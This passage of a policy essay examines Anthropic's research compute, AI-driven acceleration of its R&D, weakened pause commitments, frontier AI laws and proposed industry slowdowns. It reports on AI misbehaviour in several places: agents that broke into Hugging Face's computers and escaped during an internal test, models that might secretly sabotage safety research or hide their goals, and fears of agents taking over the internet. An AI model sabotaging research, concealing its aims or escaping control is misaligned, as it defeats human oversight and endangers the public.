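Such audits should be feasible because compute is unusually easy to check. The company calls compute one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research in its account of the measurements, quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

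### Faster capability research

Safety took about 6% of research compute while the rest of Anthropic's research was speeding up. IT之家 reports that by August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. To calculate these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. The figures therefore depend heavily on Claude's judgment of its own contribution.

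For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked inside the company for 11 weeks. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined unpublished data. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

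Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

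Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a reasonable safety argument, but a company protecting its commercial secrets would say the same.

Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit and money too little. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which researchers need compute to test their ideas:

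software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do and compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. But researchers with twice as many ideas can use twice as much compute. If the company doubles that too, progress doubles. In this case, 55% of the gain comes from AI's help and 45% from the extra compute. (These shares use logarithms, because the two effects multiply.)

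Tadepalli applies this division to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, AI's share is then 44%, research compute's is 36%, and other causes account for the remaining 20%. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute had not caused the acceleration, but more compute for experiments could still have contributed.

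The calculation assumes that Anthropic can keep adding compute at the same cost per unit. If each doubling of research compute made the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive, AI's share would return to 80%. Tadepalli considers this unlikely, and one of the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed named compute as a remaining bottleneck. Tadepalli's generous reading of METR's figure is that METR credited AI with the extra compute because the compute was worth buying only once AI could supply the ideas.

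If Tadepalli is right, funding directly affects how quickly a developer approaches dangerous capabilities. The same equation suggests that more safety research would slow Anthropic's software progress only a little. If Anthropic doubled safety's share of research compute from 6% to 12% and took the difference evenly from all other research, compute for that other research would fall by 6.4% and software progress would slow by about 3%. Quadrupling the share to 24% would slow progress by about 9%. These figures assume that the equation applies to all the other research and that the safety team could use the extra compute well, but they make it hard to argue that Anthropic could not spare more compute for safety.

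A simpler possible explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic was late to start training models to reason at length. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began this kind of training. Anthropic's progress doubled about a year later. AI assistance may therefore have played a smaller part than METR believes.

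### A warning threshold

One of Anthropic's safety rules depends on what caused the acceleration. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the change must plausibly come from AI, not from more compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

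If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. On Tadepalli's figures, the speedup from AI alone would be only 1.44 times. A company that buys more research compute could therefore argue that it has not met the threshold, even though its models are improving just as quickly. Whatever its cause, faster progress gives safety researchers less time to study each new model.

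Anthropic's earlier analysis may have underestimated how near this point was. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this, suggesting that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would be enough, whereas Anthropic's estimate implied about fortyfold. Cotra's calculation from METR's results gives roughly tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

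METR has twice reviewed what Anthropic publishes about this danger. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again concluded that the risk had been low, but said that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic deserves credit for letting outsiders publish these criticisms, but its own analysis was weaker than one would expect from a company with its money and expertise.

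### The promise to pause

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, described the original Responsible Scaling Policy as a pledge to stop building more capable systems if Anthropic could not control them or ensure they were safe. In early 2026, the third version of the policy removed the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The race to the top is another reason. If Anthropic stopped while its rivals continued, it would lose its place at the frontier and, according to Amodei's theory, much of its influence over them. The world might then reach the same capabilities slightly later, with less careful companies in the lead.

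But this reasoning would justify abandoning any precaution that is expensive enough to threaten Anthropic's position. Competitors are usually still racing, so a promise that depends on what they do gives little protection when it is most needed. Anthropic also gave up the promise when it had more money than ever, so it was better able to survive a pause than when it made the promise.

Calvin also complains that Anthropic's second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" places no binding limits on how the company uses its models internally. If internal models are doubling the speed of capability research, a rule that applies only to public releases does not cover an important part of the danger.

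Anthropic's training pause in the summer of 2026 shows that it will sometimes stop without such a promise, but the pause was short and OpenAI was also slowing down.

### Mythos Preview and the Pentagon

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which estimates scores from a graph, finds a gain of about eight points on a broad capability index in two months, compared with about six months for a gain of that size previously. Anthropic was worried about the model's hacking ability, so it gave access only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

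Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Amodei lists the delay among choices that were commercially costly and good for safety. The delay probably cost far more than OpenAI's nine-month delay of GPT-2, because businesses would have paid for Mythos. Restricting the release protected the public from hackers, but it didn't slow the race, because Anthropic could continue to use the model in its own research.

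Anthropic made a different kind of sacrifice in its dispute with the American government. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, declared the company a "supply-chain risk".

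A federal court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company tells investors that the dispute could harm its reputation and cause customers to delay or cancel purchases.

Anthropic's fast growth elsewhere made this loss easier to bear. A developer that depended on the government for most of its income might have accepted the terms. Anthropic's size also gave the refusal more weight, since a very small developer would have had no such contract to refuse. But limiting what one customer could do with the models is different from making the models safer or developing them more slowly.

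Amodei also mentions strict safeguards against biological weapons, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a plan to give 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's list covers the company's expansion, including deals for $500 billion of compute, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei calls these ordinary business, which may be fair. The question is whether, at this scale, they increase the danger by more than the company's sacrifices reduce it.

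### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says its models write much of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. This could speed up safety research but make it less trustworthy, because a model that secretly pursued other aims could sabotage the work or influence the training of its successors. The company adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how safe they are.

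Nolan also quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. This supports Trout's point that little insurance is available, and it means outsiders would bear much of the loss.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible to investors. If he is right, Anthropic may do more for safety than it promises its shareholders. But new investors will have bought shares expecting Anthropic to automate AI research as fast as its rivals, and they may object if it stops.

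### Who can protect safety spending

Public shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two further protections:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board.
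- A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

Ordinary investors therefore cannot vote out the board for spending too much on safety. The trustees' shares and the founders' special share pay their holders nothing, although the founders can also own ordinary stock.

This gives the managers freedom to spend on safety but does not require them to. A public benefit corporation has to balance several interests, and no rule requires 6%, or any other share, of research compute to go to safety. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If the founders decided that Anthropic had to move faster, the trust might not be able to stop them.

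Shareholders can also exert pressure without voting. Anthropic pays employees partly in stock and may need to raise more money for its compute, so a falling share price would make it harder to keep staff and buy chips. The structure protects strongly against a hostile shareholder vote but less well against the need to keep growing. OpenAI's directors also had legal control, but their attempt to dismiss Altman failed.

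Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, is another form of accountability. It assesses the company against five goals, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety, and includes comments from the trust. Regular reports could make neglecting safety embarrassing, but Anthropic chose the goals and assesses its own progress.

### Whether the frontier would be safer without Anthropic

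Some people who worked at Anthropic have concluded that its strategy is failing, including Benton, who left its safety team, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. A month later, Bengio published an open letter urging safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier companies.

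Others doubt Anthropic's motives. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that the company called for an industry-wide slowdown while hurrying to sell shares, which led observers to connect its safety message with its valuation. The timing supports that suspicion somewhat, but Anthropic's founders held these views long before they had shares to sell, and the Pentagon dispute seems unlikely to have been meant to attract investors.

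Anthropic's supporters reply that if it stopped developing frontier models, less careful companies would take its customers, its chips and much of its influence over new laws. Influence within the company would likewise pass to others if its best safety researchers followed Bengio's advice and left. They might do good work elsewhere, but the colleagues who stayed could care less about safety than they did, and outsiders can study a company's unreleased models only with its permission.

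Whether this reply succeeds depends on how rivals respond to Anthropic. Suppose without a careful developer, whichever company finishes first has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. A careful developer with a 20% chance then enters and finishes first half the time. If nobody else changes, the overall risk falls to 30%. If the extra competition leads the others to take less care and their risk rises to 55%, the overall risk is 37.5%, still below the original 40%. But if the careful developer also takes less care to keep up, and its own risk rises to 30%, the overall risk is 42.5%, higher than if it had never entered.

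Nobody can measure these probabilities. Anthropic's safeguards, published evaluations and support for legislation are reasons to think that it has lowered the risk from other developers, but its weakened promise to pause is a reason to think that competition has raised the risk from Anthropic itself. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic now sets the pace of frontier development, it is also harder to argue that the same models would have arrived just as soon without Anthropic.

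Calvin's list includes a remark by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepts that the company could have handled this better, but the remark follows from the belief that a careful developer must be at the frontier. Only one company can be first, so if each believes it is the careful one, they will all race.

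## Laws and agreements aimed at the largest developers

Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, which should make them easier to oversee. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks and the equivalent of two and a half staff. Repeating it at five developers would take one person about three years, and at 500 developers about 300 years. A few companies can also reach an agreement more easily than hundreds can. Recent American laws place most of their duties on the largest developers. In September 2026, the heads of those companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down.

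### Which developers the laws cover

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control. Lawmakers wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk too, and that this might require another law.

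A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover topics including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. But the developer decides how strict the framework is, and it has a reason to promise little because the state can fine it for breaking those promises. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

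Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit checks the developer's compliance with the law, not whether its models are safe. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

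New York's RAISE Act also takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to act as a national standard, since developers offer the same models throughout the country.

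The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold for its rules on the most powerful models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate models below that level. Developers of models in either group must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that European developers report to regulators, whereas California requires developers to publish a report.

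### Two developers with equally capable models

Suppose two developers each use 2 × 10^26 operations to train equally capable models. One had revenue of $2 billion last year and the other had $100 million. The table lists their duties in California and Illinois once the Illinois law is fully in effect.

| Duty | Revenue of $2 billion | Revenue of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
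| Report critical incidents (within 15 days in California, 72 hours in Illinois) | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
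| Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally | Yes | No |
| Pay for an annual independent audit (Illinois) | Yes | No |
| Register and share the cost of administration (Illinois) | Yes | No |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in Illinois | None |

The smaller developer's duties have little force because the civil penalties apply only to large developers. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can still sue the smaller developer in California. If both developers offered their models in Europe, they would have the same duties there.

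The American thresholds are based on revenue, not funding. A start-up that had raised $10 billion but sold almost nothing would count as small unless a larger company controlled it. Among the cancer drug developers that Guedj and Scharfstein studied, the start-ups with plenty of cash and no product to sell were the most eager to continue with weak projects. If AI developers behave the same way, the laws may exempt some of the companies that most need watching.

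California's fines are also small for a company well above the threshold. A $1 million fine equals about 17 hours of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, but about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models rises with a large company's revenue, since it is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that would be about $2 billion.

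The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it looks. California's definition covers deaths, injuries, very large losses, and models that deceive their developer to escape control, but the deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers without injuring anyone or causing much economic damage, so whether the law required a report would depend on that last condition, which is debatable.

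### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should focus on companies rather than individual models. Many dangers come from how a company works, including who can use an unreleased model and how well the company protects it from theft. Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do, partly because developers can improve results by letting a model reason for longer. Rules that apply only to companies above a set level of spending on AI research would cover the frontier developers and spare most start-ups and universities.

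The Hugging Face incident supports this argument because the agents escaped during an internal test, to which a rule about releasing models would not have applied. SB 53 already combines the two approaches. It covers developers based on the compute they used for one model, but their revenue determines most of their duties, many of which concern company practices. A spending trigger would also cover the start-up with $10 billion and no sales.

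The main objection is that a capable small developer would escape these rules. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations today would take 5 × 10^25 next year. Its developer would fall below the American compute threshold and escape even the basic duties, although the model would be just as dangerous. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only lawmakers can change them.

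SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, but people who download one can cheaply remove its safeguards. Those people are not frontier developers under the law, because they have not used enough compute themselves. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for hacking was six to seven months behind the best closed models. If that gap persists, restrictions on the largest developers would only delay the spread of a dangerous capability by about half a year, though that could be long enough to repair vulnerable software.

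### Amodei's plan to slow down

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked for much more than these laws require, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. Slowing down made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about such dangers. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

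Anthropic committed on its own to only the first of the plan's three steps, which would let outside evaluators work inside the company, as supervisors sometimes do at banks, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. That right has limits in practice, since Anthropic removed from METR's October assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

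The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. This depends on rivals and, for some kinds of agreement, on governments. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes how Amodei ranks these agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, testing models before release, a "speed limit" on models that improve their own successors, and a general slowdown.

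Other leaders responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White), Hassabis called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed more work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluators but did not want a handful of companies to control AI. China's foreign ministry accused the American companies of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down.

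OpenAI's response is some evidence for the "race to the top". In the November sequel, Amodei describes one way it works. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those companies then take an interest in those practices. But admitting evaluators is a smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so a rival that copies the first might not copy the second. Companies can also drop voluntary commitments when they become inconvenient. White reports that Anthropic had recently decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing.

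Later that month, President Trump and six companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies made voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

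By November Amodei was asking for legislation, because a single company that refused to cooperate could endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his proposals:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block their release, internal use or training.
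- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could work on its successors.
- The law would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

Anthropic also took two steps on its own. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for capability research, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The postponement is a sacrifice if rivals continue. The waiting period is less demanding, because the previous model could keep doing research in the meantime, and if a new model arrived every four months, 14 days would be about 12% of the time between models. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

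The prospects for a federal law are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, said that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

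### When slowing down together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly could easily violate this ban. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of prosecution may deter even useful cooperation, such as joint testing and sharing information. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) adds that the law might prevent a coordinated pause.

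In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to test for another three months, an agreement to test would protect the public, but it would also raise each company's profit by $2 billion. Courts are suspicious of such agreements because illegal cartels also aim to raise their members' profits. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a public safety argument from a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price.

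Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs do not claim the safety concerns are false. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' public replies as acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. These are only allegations, but the case shows that companies can face legal risk merely for saying publicly that they will slow down together.

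Amodei asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Constantin notes that the EU could not easily provide one, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and has since created a limited safe harbour only for agreements on sustainability. Altman did not think that OpenAI needed to wait for an exemption. Critics doubt that companies should get one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Huamani and Chan quote Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere and wrote in response to the essay that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

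A law that set the pace of AI development would avoid much of this problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a private agreement. It would also bind companies that preferred not to join one.

### Limiting the share of compute for capability research

Any limit on pace needs a way to catch cheating. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log all its computing work, recording who ran each job, when, on which chips and with what data or model. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs. Work that improved capabilities at all would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classified as capability research. An outside auditor would verify the results.

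Larsen and Dean accept that this basic version would not stop a company determined to cheat, which could use compute outside the log or label capability research as something else. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to evade it. Nobody has tested that estimate at a frontier developer. If the 6% means percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 20% for capability research might be using 26%, still far below the 66% in Larsen and Dean's example of a company under no limit.

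In their example with a limit on compute, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company could therefore earn more while slowing down, if customers wanted the extra service. This makes such a limit easier for a commercial developer to accept than a complete pause, although Gan's model suggests that the best division depends on how much compute customers can use.

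A fixed limit on the percentage of compute used for capability research would restrain a growing company only temporarily. Cutting that share from 66% to 20% would reduce the compute for capability research by a factor of 3.3. If total compute then grew fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic's compute spending, capability research would be back at its original level in about ten months. At OpenAI's threefold growth, it would take 13 months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or also cap total compute.

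The same arithmetic makes it less risky to exempt small developers. If the leader could use only 20% of its compute for capability research and an exempt company used 66%, the exempt company would need about 30% as much total compute to match the leader. An exempt company with a tenth of the leader's total compute would have only about a third as much for capability research. It could still catch up by copying the leader's methods or training on answers from the leader's models, so the exemption would be safer if leaders protected their work well.

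### How companies influence the rules

Rich companies can also use their money to prevent regulation or obtain rules that suit them. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 American elections by mid-October. Leading the Future, a fund that opposes strict regulation, had more than $31 million left at the end of June and had supported over 40 candidates from both parties. Greg Brockman of OpenAI withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

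Curi gives no total for the industry, so these figures do not show which side spent more. They do show that a company's wealth does not translate directly into political influence. Public distrust of AI has made some candidates wary of the industry's money, and employees can resist their own executives. This could change, since $48 million is only about six hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The safety money is also not entirely independent of the industry. Some donors work for AI developers, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that has long funded safety groups, has close ties to Anthropic executives.

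Companies can also benefit from regulation that they support. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued in 2025 that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei succeeded in blocking a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports similar criticism of a statement in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI. Critics also asked why the industry needed the government to stop work that it could stop itself. The two-developer example explains why, since each company does better by continuing if its rival does.

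The state laws do little to protect incumbents from start-ups, because developers with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the most expensive duties. The burden relative to size is heaviest for companies just above that threshold. If an annual audit cost $5 million, it would equal 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. Compulsory testing and government approval could be a greater obstacle for start-ups. If they applied to every frontier model, as Amodei's November proposals seem to imply, a new developer would need approval before it had earned any revenue.

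A slowdown could also protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Under a 20% limit, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 for capability research, while one with 100,000 chips could use only 20,000. Karpf objects to letting Amodei set the pace partly because Anthropic is winning the race. But preserving a lead is not always bad for safety, since in some race models a secure leader can take more care. A rule could therefore both enrich the company that proposed it and reduce the danger, which is a good reason for someone else to write and enforce it.
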